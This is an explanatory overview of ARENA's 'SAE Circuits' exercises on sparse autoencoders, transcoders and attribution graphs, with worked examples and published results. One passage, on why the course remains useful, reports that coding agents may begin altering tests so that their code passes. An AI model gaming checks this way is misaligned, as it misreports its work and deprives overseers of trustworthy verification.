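# ARENA exercise set 1.4.2, "SAE Circuits"

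## What the exercise set contains and what it requires

"SAE Circuits" is exercise set 1.4.2 in the curriculum of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. ARENA is a four-to-five-week bootcamp that teaches the machine learning engineering required for technical safety work. It takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for AI safety organisations. Eight cohorts had completed it by the summer of 2026, and a ninth was due to start in October. Each cohort has around 30 places, but anyone can study the exercises online for free. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, wrote the set, which is part of the chapter on transformer interpretability. That chapter covers how language models compute their outputs internally.

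A circuit is a set of model components and connections that a researcher proposes as the explanation of some behaviour. In these exercises, the components come mostly from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Students first compute gradients between the units of different SAEs, which measure how much a small change in one unit would change another unit later in the model. They then work with transcoders, related networks that imitate one part of a transformer layer. The later exercises cover attribution graphs, which trace how the parts of a single prompt led to the model's output. Students write the code for these graphs themselves, including the backward passes that compute each gradient and the pruning that removes weak connections. They then use circuit-tracer, an existing library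 for building such graphs, to run causal experiments.

McDougall published the first version of this material in October 2024 as part of a much longer set, then numbered 1.3.2, which also covered single SAEs and how to train them. The circuits part covered transcoders and gradients between SAE units, but not attribution graphs. In late February 2026 McDougall announced a large expansion of the course and split the long set in two. Work with individual SAEs moved to 1.3.3, and circuits moved to 1.4.2, with attribution graphs added. The announcement used the heading "Attribution Graphs" for 1.4.2, but Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, a self-studier's log from August, lists the same exercises as "SAE Circuits". Older posts that direct readers to 1.3.2 for SAEs are now misleading, because that number belongs to a set on function vectors and model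 steering.

### Transformers, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that read from this vector and add to it. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

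A model can represent more properties of text than its residual stream has dimensions by giving each property a direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlaps seldom cause much interference because few of the properties are present in any one passage. But superposition also means that a single coordinate or neuron usually mixes several unrelated properties.

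Researchers train SAEs to undo this mixing. An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each unit in its dictionary. Each such unit is a latent. Latent i has an encoder direction eᵢ, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it contributes to the output when it does. In the standard design the encoder computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

where b and cᵢ are learned offsets and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

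x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The reconstruction term penalises any difference between the rebuilt vector and the original. The sparsity term penalises activity among the latents. Google PAIR's introduction to the method explains that this pushes the network to use fewer of them at once. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Designers usually hold each decoder direction dᵢ at length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the sparsity penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match.

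A toy case with two dimensions and three latents shows the trade. The decoder directions point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), the encoder directions equal them, and all offsets are zero. If the activation is (2, 0), twice the first direction, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. ReLU removes the negative values, so only the first latent fires, and the reconstruction is exact. If the first two directions are both present at strength 2, the activation is (1, √3) and the encoder computes 1, 1 and −2. The correct two latents fire, but at half strength, so the SAE recovers only half of the vector. Three directions fit into two dimensions as long as only one is active at a time. Real SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained, and attribution graphs have to include that remainder as separate error nodes.

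The sparsity penalty also makes latent activations systematically too small. In the example where one latent fires, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is minimized at f = 2 − λ/2, a little below the true value of 2. Several later designs avoid this shrinkage. A JumpReLU SAE keeps values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, while a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest values.

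Real dictionaries have many more latents than the space they describe has dimensions. The usual example in Decode Research's *SAELens*, the documentation of a library described below, is an SAE for layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The residual stream there has 2,304 dimensions and the SAE has about 16,000 latents, roughly seven per dimension.

Many papers and tools call a latent a "feature". Some authors avoid the word because it also means a property that the model itself represents and uses. Using "feature" for both assumes that latents match such properties, which has to be tested. Training rewards sparse and accurate reconstruction, and a dictionary can achieve both even when one latent covers two unrelated properties or several latents share what the model treats as one property. The distinction matters more for circuits than for single SAEs, because a circuit drawn between latents explains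 the model only as far as the latents correspond to something in it.

### The software

TransformerLens is an open-source Python library that loads open language models and lets the user cache, edit, remove or replace any internal activation as the model runs. It does this through hooks, which are functions that the user attaches to named points in the network, such as the residual stream as it enters layer 0. When the computation reaches that point, the hook receives the activation and can store it or return a different one for the rest of the model to use. The user can cache activations to see what a latent did on a prompt, or replace an activation to see what would have happened if it had been different. Every causal test of a circuit is based on this kind of replacement.

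Larson (2026) announced version 3 of the library in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April, about seven weeks after McDougall released the exercises. Earlier versions reimplemented each model inside the library. Version 3 wraps the original implementation from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, in an interface called TransformerBridge. Older code still runs through a compatibility layer, but Larson intends to remove the old loading class, HookedTransformer, in the next major version.

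Porting old code to the new interface can change a model's internal activations, because the two loaders have different defaults. The old loader adjusted the model's weights, for example by centring those that write to the residual stream. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the new one leaves the weights alone unless the user asks for the adjustment. The model's predictions are the same either way, but an SAE trained on one form of the model can give wrong latents on the other without any error message.

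SAELens downloads pretrained SAEs, encodes activations into latents, and decodes latents back into activations. It can also run SAEs inside a TransformerLens model, so a student can read latents during a forward pass or change them and watch the output. TransformerLens briefly had its own class for this, but Meyer announced its removal in *TransformerLens 2.0* and directed users to SAELens. The SAEs are ordinary modules in PyTorch, the standard Python library for neural networks, so they also work on activations from other tools.

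Depscope, a package tracker, lists TransformerLens 3.1.0 and SAELens 6.43.0 as the current versions in its undated entries *transformer-lens* and *sae-lens*. SAELens had gone through 239 releases by then, so its version number will soon be out of date. Circuit-tracer is also changing. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) reported in April, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, that it now accepts TopK transcoders.

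Each latent is identified only by an index, so students need a way to find out what it responds to. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes the site as a public database of data from inside models, with free tools for testing ideas about them. Its dashboard for a latent shows the texts on which the latent fired most strongly, how often it fires, and the tokens whose logits its decoder direction raises or lowers most.

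One Neuronpedia dashboard shows a latent from an SAE that has 131,072 latents and was trained on the residual stream after layer 9 of its model. The tokens the latent promotes are nearly all spellings of "dashboard", with scores up to 2.17. The negative scores go no lower than −0.36, and their tokens have no evident connection with one another. The latent is active on 0.003% of tokens. If that figure refers to the dashboard's sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, the latent fired fewer than a hundred times in about three million tokens.

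Labeling a latent quickly from such a page is risky. Neuronpedia warned at its launch that the strongest examples can mislead, which is why the site lets users run a latent on their own text. Many dashboards also include a short description written by a language model, and Neuronpedia concedes that these are often wrong. A student who uses these descriptions to name the nodes of a circuit carries any errors into the explanation.

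### Prerequisites, time and ways of working

McDougall recommends one prerequisite, set 1.1, in which students build a transformer from scratch. Set 1.2, which introduces mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the algorithms a network has learned), is useful groundwork. McDougall names no other dependencies, so students may skip 1.3.3, but that set teaches the use of individual SAEs, and anyone new to SAEs who skips it will have to learn the basics elsewhere. ARENA expects applicants to its bootcamp to code well in Python and to know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Kaieda usually got stuck by losing track of the shapes of multidimensional arrays, and found the mathematics less of an obstacle.

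McDougall estimates that the set takes one to two days. Kaieda, citing the official setup page, describes three ways to run ARENA's exercises. The first is Google Colab, which runs notebooks in a browser and needs no installation. The other two use a copy of the course files in the VS Code editor, where people can work either in the notebooks or in an empty Python file. ARENA strongly recommends the empty file to people who attend in person. The course also has instructions for renting graphics processors when the work is too heavy for a laptop or free Colab. After Kaieda manually installed the packages on the course's list, SAELens, a package for SAE work, was missing even though the list included it, so ARENA's own installation script is safer. Kaieda had not yet reached the SAE sets in sections 1.3 and 1.4, so this account covers only the setup, not the exercises.

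Earlier versions of the course advised students to write their answers without GitHub Copilot, on the grounds that details such as the exact matrix multiplications in attention are worth working out by hand. McDougall still partly agrees, but now leans towards telling more people to go through the material faster with a language model and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. The course website has a chat sidebar for this purpose.

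McDougall argues that the course is worth taking even though a coding agent can implement a paper directly, because the notebooks have been checked to run, they come in a sensible order with tests and context, and some exercises show students how this kind of research goes wrong. The last reason seems the strongest. McDougall observes that agents quickly write a decent first version but may start to alter the tests in later rounds so that their code passes. A student who has never computed a gradient between two latents would have trouble noticing this.

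### What participants reported

ARENA 8.0, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, was the first cohort to receive the expanded material. ARENA surveyed its 26 participants before the first day and again on the last, and their average confidence in circuit identification rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Among the 29 participants of ARENA 7.0, who attended in January and February, before the expansion, it had risen from 4.2 to 8.7. Several ARENA 8.0 participants found the interpretability week more intense than the rest of the course, and some reported that they and others had got through only about half of the intended material.

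Confidence grew by 3.6 points with the new exercises on offer and by 4.5 points without them, in ARENA 7.0, when the curriculum had no attribution graphs. It would be wrong to conclude from these figures that the new exercises did harm or that they produced the 3.6-point gain, because the survey question covers circuit identification in general. Participants also practise that elsewhere in the same week, notably in set 1.4.1, where they study a well-known circuit for working out which name completes a sentence.

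It is also unclear how many people in ARENA 8.0 did set 1.4.2. After the core exercises of the interpretability week, participants choose from many topics. The chapter has twelve sets and the week has five days, so even someone who finished one set a day would leave most of the chapter undone. The people who covered half of the intended material may never have opened this set.

The two cohorts also had different backgrounds. Twelve people in ARENA 8.0 held or were pursuing doctorates, against seven in ARENA 7.0, and fewer had worked as software engineers. Each cohort had under 30 people, so a few cautious or generous raters can shift an average noticeably. The ratings measure how people feel about their ability, and the way people use the scale can change. A significant minority in ARENA 8.0 decided in hindsight that they had underrated themselves at the start. The second survey came three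 weeks after the interpretability week, and by then participants had also covered reinforcement learning and model evaluations and done a research project of their own. To isolate the effect of one or two days' work on this exercise set, ARENA would need to know who did it and give those people a circuit-finding task before and after.

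## Measuring how one latent affects another

The first task, computing gradients between latents, uses two SAEs at different layers of the same model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, showed how to do this efficiently in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the model as far as the early layer and take its activation x.
2. Encode x with the early SAE to get the latent activations fᵢ, decode them to get the reconstruction x̂, and compute the error ε = x − x̂.
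3. Replace x with the sum b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + ε, and run the model on to the later layer.
4. Encode the activation there with the second SAE to get the later latents gⱼ.
5. Run a backward pass from gⱼ to find its gradient with respect to each fᵢ.

Step 3 leaves the value of x unchanged but adds the latents to the calculation that PyTorch records, so the backward pass can compute their gradients. If the code leaves ε as x − x̂, any change in a latent changes x̂ and ε by equal and opposite amounts, so every latent's gradient is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore have PyTorch treat ε as a constant. This distorts the gradients of anything before the SAE, so they also copy the gradient at the rebuilt activation back to the original one. By the chain rule, the gradient for fᵢ should equal the gradient for x dotted with the decoder direction dᵢ, which can be used to check the result.

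Only pairs in which both latents are active need measuring. An inactive earlier latent contributes nothing, and an inactive later one has a gradient of zero because its ReLU is flat below zero. Each SAE in the Pythia-70M study has 32,768 latents, so there are about a billion possible pairs between two SAEs. But on an average token, 54 latents were active in the residual stream at layer 1 and 108 at layer 2, which leaves about 5,800 pairs.

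### Attribution

The gradient gives the effect of one unit of the early latent. Multiplying it by the early latent's activation gives the attribution:

attribution of i to j = fᵢ × ∂gⱼ/∂fᵢ

This estimates how much gⱼ would fall if fᵢ dropped to zero, assuming gⱼ changes linearly with fᵢ throughout the drop.

Suppose an early latent has activation 3 and decoder direction (1, 0), and the rest of the activation vector is (0, 1), so the full vector is (3, 1). A later latent takes this vector directly as input, with encoder direction (0.5, −0.2), an offset of −0.3 and a ReLU. Its activation is 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 = 1.0. The gradient is the dot product of (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.2), which is 0.5, so the attribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. But removing the early latent changes the sum to −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, which the ReLU raises to zero, so the later latent's activation falls by only 1.0.

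An attribution can therefore be larger than the activation it helps to explain. Here the early latent contributes 1.5, the rest contribute −0.2 and the offset contributes −0.3, which add up to 1.0. Attributions divide up the sum that enters the ReLU. To find out what removing a latent does, the student has to remove it and run the model again.

Gradients can also miss an effect completely. If an early latent keeps a later one below zero, the gradient between them is zero and so is the attribution, even though removing the early latent might activate the later one.

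Marks and colleagues reduce such errors with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points (ten in their case) on the way to the actual activation. In the example, these points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The later latent is on only when the early one exceeds 1, which is true at six of the ten points, so the average gradient is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.9, close to the true 1.0. Marks and colleagues also compared both methods with exact interventions on 30 inputs. The simple gradient was mostly accurate but underestimated effects for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were clearly better there, but they require more passes through the model.

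A researcher can also compare a latent's activations on two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", instead of comparing its activation with zero. Multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient estimates how much the latent contributes to whether the model predicts "is" or "are".

### From attributions to sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues scored every latent and error term by its effect on that choice of verb and kept the ones above a threshold. They then did the same for the connections. When a connection from A to C skips the layer containing B, the gradient from A to C also includes the effect that passes through B, so they subtracted the product of the gradients from A to B and from B to C.

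Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on these grammar tasks, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison is biased towards the SAEs because some nodes are error terms, each of which is an entire vector. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model. The circuit the researchers labelled by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and accounted for only 21% of performance.

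The latents were at least easier to read than neurons. Raters recruited from ARENA's Slack channel gave randomly chosen latents an average of 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. The researchers also used a circuit to repair a classifier trained to predict people's professions on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. After a person removed the latents in the circuit that seemed to concern gender, accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

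That repair needed only the nodes. A project in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, tested whether the connections explain anything. According to David's write-up, the team applied the method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. They wanted to explain individual predictions well enough to write the explanations as pseudocode.

They looked at five prompts, starting with the latent that had the largest effect on each prediction. In two cases this latent fitted the model's top choice. One was a latent for closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and the other was a latent for "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". After "Make America Great", where the model gave "Again" a probability of 95%, the top latent promoted capitalised transition words. After "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", the top latent promoted code.

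The connections were worse. For each of the two latents that fitted, the team listed the strongest influence from each of three earlier points in the model. Each list contained one latent for casual exclamations and two with no clear meaning. The exclamation latent and one of the unclear ones were the same in both lists, although a closing parenthesis and the word "question" have little in common. David concluded that the attempt had failed and that ordinary SAEs, which each describe one point in the model, cannot be joined into full explanations.

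Five prompts and one set of SAEs are too few to settle that. David also judged the nodes strictly. After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top latent promoted surnames of various Michaels, which at least partly explains "Jordan". But the unhelpful connections are hard to dismiss, since connections are what a circuit adds to a list of latents. David credits the better results that Anthropic later published to cross-layer transcoders, which write to several layers at once. But cross-layer transcoders also differ from SAEs in that they imitate the MLP layers instead of describing activations, and the project did not test which difference matters.

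### Why an MLP layer is an obstacle

The worked example had nothing between the two latents, so its gradient of 0.5 would be the same on every prompt. With an MLP layer between them, the gradient can vary from prompt to prompt. Each neuron in the layer applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the residual stream, and a change in the early latent gets through the layer only where those neurons respond to it.

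A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) has value 1 when the activation is (3, 1), and any small change in x₁ passes through in full. If the activation on another prompt is (3, 2), the sum is −1, so the neuron outputs 0 and the same change has no effect. The early latent has activation 3 in both cases, but the neuron's gradient with respect to it is 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Real MLP layers have thousands of neurons, and a typical latent depends on many of them.

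A gradient through an MLP therefore describes only one prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one input. This does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. Averaging over many prompts gives a general figure but hides how much the connection matters on any one of them.

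### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues avoid the neurons by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder. Others had proposed the idea earlier, but this was the first detailed study of it. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, and only its target is different. It receives the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

An SAE trained on an MLP layer's output reconstructs that output, so its latents describe what the layer computed but not how. A transcoder's encoder directions apply to the layer's input and its decoder directions to the layer's output, so each latent is a small piece of the computation.

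A transcoder replaces one nonlinear layer with another, but its ReLU acts on units that are sparse and, ideally, meaningful. A researcher can therefore treat each active unit as a step in the explanation, which isn't possible with the MLP's own neurons. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024), which developed transcoders for GPT-2 small in parallel, addresses why this replacement is useful.

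With transcoders in place, the attribution becomes simple. An earlier transcoder adds fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream for each active latent, and a later latent takes the dot product of the whole stream with its encoder direction eⱼ. As long as the later latent is active, the contribution of latent i is

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the prompt, while the second comes from the trained weights and is the same for every prompt. In the worked example, they are 3 and 0.5.

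The fixed factor lets a researcher study connections without running the model on any text. It also gives what Dunefsky and colleagues call a de-embedding, which shows which tokens would activate a latent directly. This is the dot product of the latent's encoder direction with the model's initial vector for each token in the vocabulary. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly the endings of Polish and other European surnames. A large fixed factor only shows that a connection is possible, because the connection has no effect if the early latent is never active when the later one is.

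The formula doesn't account for transformers rescaling the residual stream before each layer by an amount that varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this rescaling as a constant that they measure from the activations.

### Through an attention head

The formula so far connects latents at the same token. Attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, carry information between tokens. A head computes a weight A for each earlier token, multiplies that token's vector by a fixed matrix W, and adds the weighted results to the current position. A latent at an earlier token then contributes

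fᵢ × A × (eⱼ · W dᵢ)

to the later latent. The activation and the attention weight depend on the prompt, and the last factor is again fixed. If the early latent has activation 3, the head gives its token a weight of 0.8 and the fixed factor is 0.5, the contribution is 1.2.

This treats the attention pattern A as given, so it shows what a head moved but not why the head attended to that token. Ge and colleagues explain the attention separately by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of latents, one at each token.

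Their study of brackets in GPT-2 small shows the method and the same oddity as the worked example. They traced a latent that is active inside square brackets, in text such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". An open-bracket latent in the first MLP layer supplied 104% of the traced latent's activation at the token "1" and 314% at "3". By "3" the inner bracket had closed, and a closing-bracket latent was cancelling much of the contribution. On average, 84% of the open-bracket latent's contribution came through a single attention head.

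### A blind case study

People who have seen the texts that activate a latent tend to find a circuit that fits those texts. Dunefsky and colleagues guarded against this with nine blind case studies in GPT-2 small. They picked random latents in the ninth layer's transcoder and tried to work out what each responds to without reading any prompt. They could use activations, attributions and the fixed connections, but they knew prompts and tokens only by number.

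One of these was latent 355. They searched 12,800 prompts, found 11 on which its activation exceeded 11, and chose one where it reached 11.91 at token 37. Working backwards, they found large contributions from token 37 and several tokens before it.

At token 37, the main contributors were two latents from the first layer whose de-embeddings were all variants of a semicolon. A third contributor, from the seventh layer, had its strongest fixed connections to the same two, so the token was evidently a semicolon. At token 36, there was a latent for years such as 1973 and 1966. At token 35, there was a latent whose fixed connections led back to East European surname endings and to English names such as Burnett and Hawkins. A latent for an open parenthesis was active at token 31. The text therefore seemed to contain a parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon.

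A second prompt gave the same pattern, along with a latent whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The researchers guessed that latent 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations, and then looked at the texts. The first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other top examples also fit the guess.

Many of those citations have a comma before the year, but the analysis had found no comma latent. To check whether it had missed one, the researchers tested a citation with and without the comma. The comma hardly mattered, since the latent's activation was 12.5 with it and 12.1 without. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, both values dropped to about 4.9. The circuit included the right components, but the transcoders reproduced well under half of the activation.

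The researchers counted five of the nine studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one success, they correctly guessed that a latent was largely uninterpretable. In one failure, they predicted a latent for biology as a subject of study, when it responded to sciences in general. In the other, they predicted a latent for phrases like "with a total estimated", when it depended on broad local context. They graded their own guesses, and nine latents from one layer of a small model cannot give a reliable success rate. But in seven of the studies, they also barred themselves from using prompt-specific information about first-layer latents, because those latents tend to reveal the words of the prompt. Four of those seven still succeeded.

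### The greater-than circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied a behaviour that earlier researchers had explained with neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a two-digit ending above 37. The earlier researchers had identified the layer 10 MLP as important.

Using all 100 prompts of this form, they looked for the layer-10 transcoder latents whose activation varied most with the year. The strongest inputs to these latents came through one attention head in layer 9, from first-layer latents that respond to two-digit numbers. The fixed connections alone also pointed to two-digit numbers, although these make up only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens. The layer-10 latents that varied most were active for certain ranges of years and raised the logits of the years that follow.

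They then kept only the k most variable latents, set the others to zero, and did the same with the MLP's neurons. With fewer than 24 latents, the transcoder performed better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th latent, which raises all years about equally, sharply reduced performance, but performance recovered when they left that latent out. A handful of latents achieved most of the original model's performance, but even the full transcoder did not match it.

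### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Transcoders would be of little use if they were much less accurate or readable than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues trained both kinds on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and measured how much each raised the model's prediction loss when it replaced the MLP output. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did as well or better on all three models. The researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs. They also rated 50 latents of each kind from the 410-million-parameter model without knowing which was which, and found 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, a gap too small to mean much. A larger difference was that 16 of the interpretable SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder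 latents.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made a larger comparison and proposed a variant, the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

With only 32 active latents, a plain transcoder can respond to small input changes along at most 32 directions, while an MLP layer can respond along many more. The skip path models the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, and the latents model the rest.

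To score interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each latent from sample texts, then used it to judge whether the latent had been active on highlighted tokens. The table gives the accuracy of these judgements (the paper's "fuzzing score") and the increase in the original model's loss. Each cell lists the values for the SAE, the plain transcoder and the skip transcoder in that order, with a dash where there was no plain transcoder.

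| Model | Active latents | Fuzzing score (%) | Increase in loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

Both kinds of transcoder were easier to describe than the SAEs, but the plain ones increased the loss more than the SAEs did, contrary to what Dunefsky and colleagues had found. Only the skip version was better on both measures. The SAEs were trained on MLP outputs, so the results do not show that transcoders beat SAEs trained on the residual stream. Transcoders also had absorption, a known fault of SAEs in which a general latent such as "starts with L" stays off for "lion" because a more specific latent already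 covers that case. In a circuit, this would look like a missing connection.

Paulo and colleagues ran no circuit analysis, but they expected skip transcoders to be better for it because their error is lower. A later review by researchers from several organisations, including Paulo, Shabalin and McDougall, tested this. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that on GPT-2 the skip version reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately but generally scored lower on how much of the computation the latents captured. They suspect that the skip path passes on errors from earlier layers. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the skip version had some advantage. Cross-layer transcoders did better than either, but plain per-layer ones were not far behind and are still used. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, traces circuits in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with per-layer transcoders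 of 163,840 latents each.

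## Building and pruning an attribution graph

In the second task, students move from pairs of latents to a graph of everything that led to one prediction. They write the hooks, the backward passes and the pruning code themselves. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), building on the transcoder attributions of Dunefsky and colleagues.

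An attribution graph describes a single prompt and has four kinds of node:

- **Tokens**: the initial vector of each token in the prompt.
- **Latents**: each transcoder latent that is active at a given position. A latent active at two positions has two nodes.
- **Error nodes**: one for each layer and position, for the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.
- **Logits**: the most likely next tokens.

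Edges run from tokens, latents and error nodes to latents and logits. No edges lead into an error node, so any path traced back to one ends there without an explanation.

An 18-layer research model at Anthropic completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph for this completion has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through latents that promote the word's first letter and then through latents that promote "DAG".

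### The local replacement model

The edges connect transcoder latents, so the transcoders must replace the MLP layers. Simply swapping them in changes the model's behaviour, because the error in one layer alters the input to the next. With Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

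The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and store its attention patterns, normalisation factors, and MLP inputs and outputs.
2. Run the transcoders on the stored MLP inputs and record which latents are active.
3. Subtract each transcoder's output from the true MLP output, and store the difference as an error vector.
4. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder plus the error vector.
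5. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their stored values.

If an MLP layer outputs (2, 1) and the transcoder outputs (1.5, 1), the error vector is (0.5, 0). Adding the error vector to the transcoder's output restores the original output, so every later activation and the final logits match the original model exactly. The match holds only for this prompt, since another prompt would need different error vectors. The error vectors guarantee this match however bad the transcoders are, so it is not evidence that the transcoders compute their outputs the same way the MLP layers do.

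Bad transcoders instead lead to large error nodes. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal.

### One backward pass per node

An early latent s writes the vector fₛdₛ to the residual stream. This vector can reach a later latent t by staying in the stream or by passing through attention heads. The stream only adds vectors together. A head with a frozen pattern multiplies the vector by a constant and a fixed matrix, and normalisation with a frozen factor divides it by a constant. All of these steps are linear, so their combined effect over every route from s to t is a single matrix J. The edge is

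fₛ × (eₜ · J dₛ)

Suppose the early latent has activation 3. The direct route has a factor of 0.5, so it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A head that attends to the same position with weight 0.2 has a fixed factor of −0.5, so it contributes 3 × 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.3. The edge is the sum of the two contributions, 1.2. For a token or error node, the formula uses the node's own vector in place of fₛdₛ.

Students can compute all the edges into t with one backward pass, instead of computing J for each pair. They take the dot product of eₜ with the residual stream where t reads it, and run the backward pass from the result. PyTorch then returns a gradient for every earlier layer and position. The edge from a node to t is the dot product of the vector the node writes with the gradient at that point. When t is a logit, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* replaces eₜ with the vector that turns the residual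 stream into the score of the logit's token, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary.

The student has to stop gradients at the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the MLP outputs. If the MLP outputs were left attached, the gradient would pass through intermediate layers, and each edge would include the indirect effects that Marks and colleagues had to subtract from their SAE circuits. The graph already represents those effects as separate paths.

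Linearity also lets students test their code. The edges into a latent, plus any constant offsets, should add up to its value before the activation function. If they don't, the code has omitted a source or failed to detach something from the gradient computation.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not explain why a head attended where it did, which is what needs explaining on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the earlier token matters because it came after "Aunt".

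A multiple-choice question had the same problem. Asked when World War II ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B and to a latent active on tokens following "(b)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three latents active on correct answers, and interventions confirmed that they mattered. How these latents direct attention is still partly a guess.

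Adding attention to the graph is difficult because attention scores split into contributions from pairs of latents, as in the work of Ge and colleagues. The number of possible contributions therefore grows with the square of the number of latents. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues mentioned an extension that covers attention, but nobody had yet reproduced it on an open model. By April 2026, a group called OpenMOSS had built graphs that replace both attention and the MLP layers with sparse components, as Lin and colleagues reported. Neuronpedia can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, it lists the latents, alone and in pairs, that contributed most to where the head attended.

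### The pruning algorithm

Around a hundred latents are active at each position in Anthropic's graphs, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the logits. The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues has six steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. The results form a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source.
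3. Add up the influence along paths of every length:

   B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A² covers paths with two edges, A³ those with three, and so on. The series ends because the graph has no loops.
4. Average the logit rows of B, weighted by the logits' probabilities, to get each node's influence.
5. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones, up to 80% of the total influence.
6. Recalculate influence on the remaining graph. Score each edge by its normalised weight times its target's influence, and keep the top edges, up to 98% of the total score.

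The researchers chose both thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and producing a readable graph.

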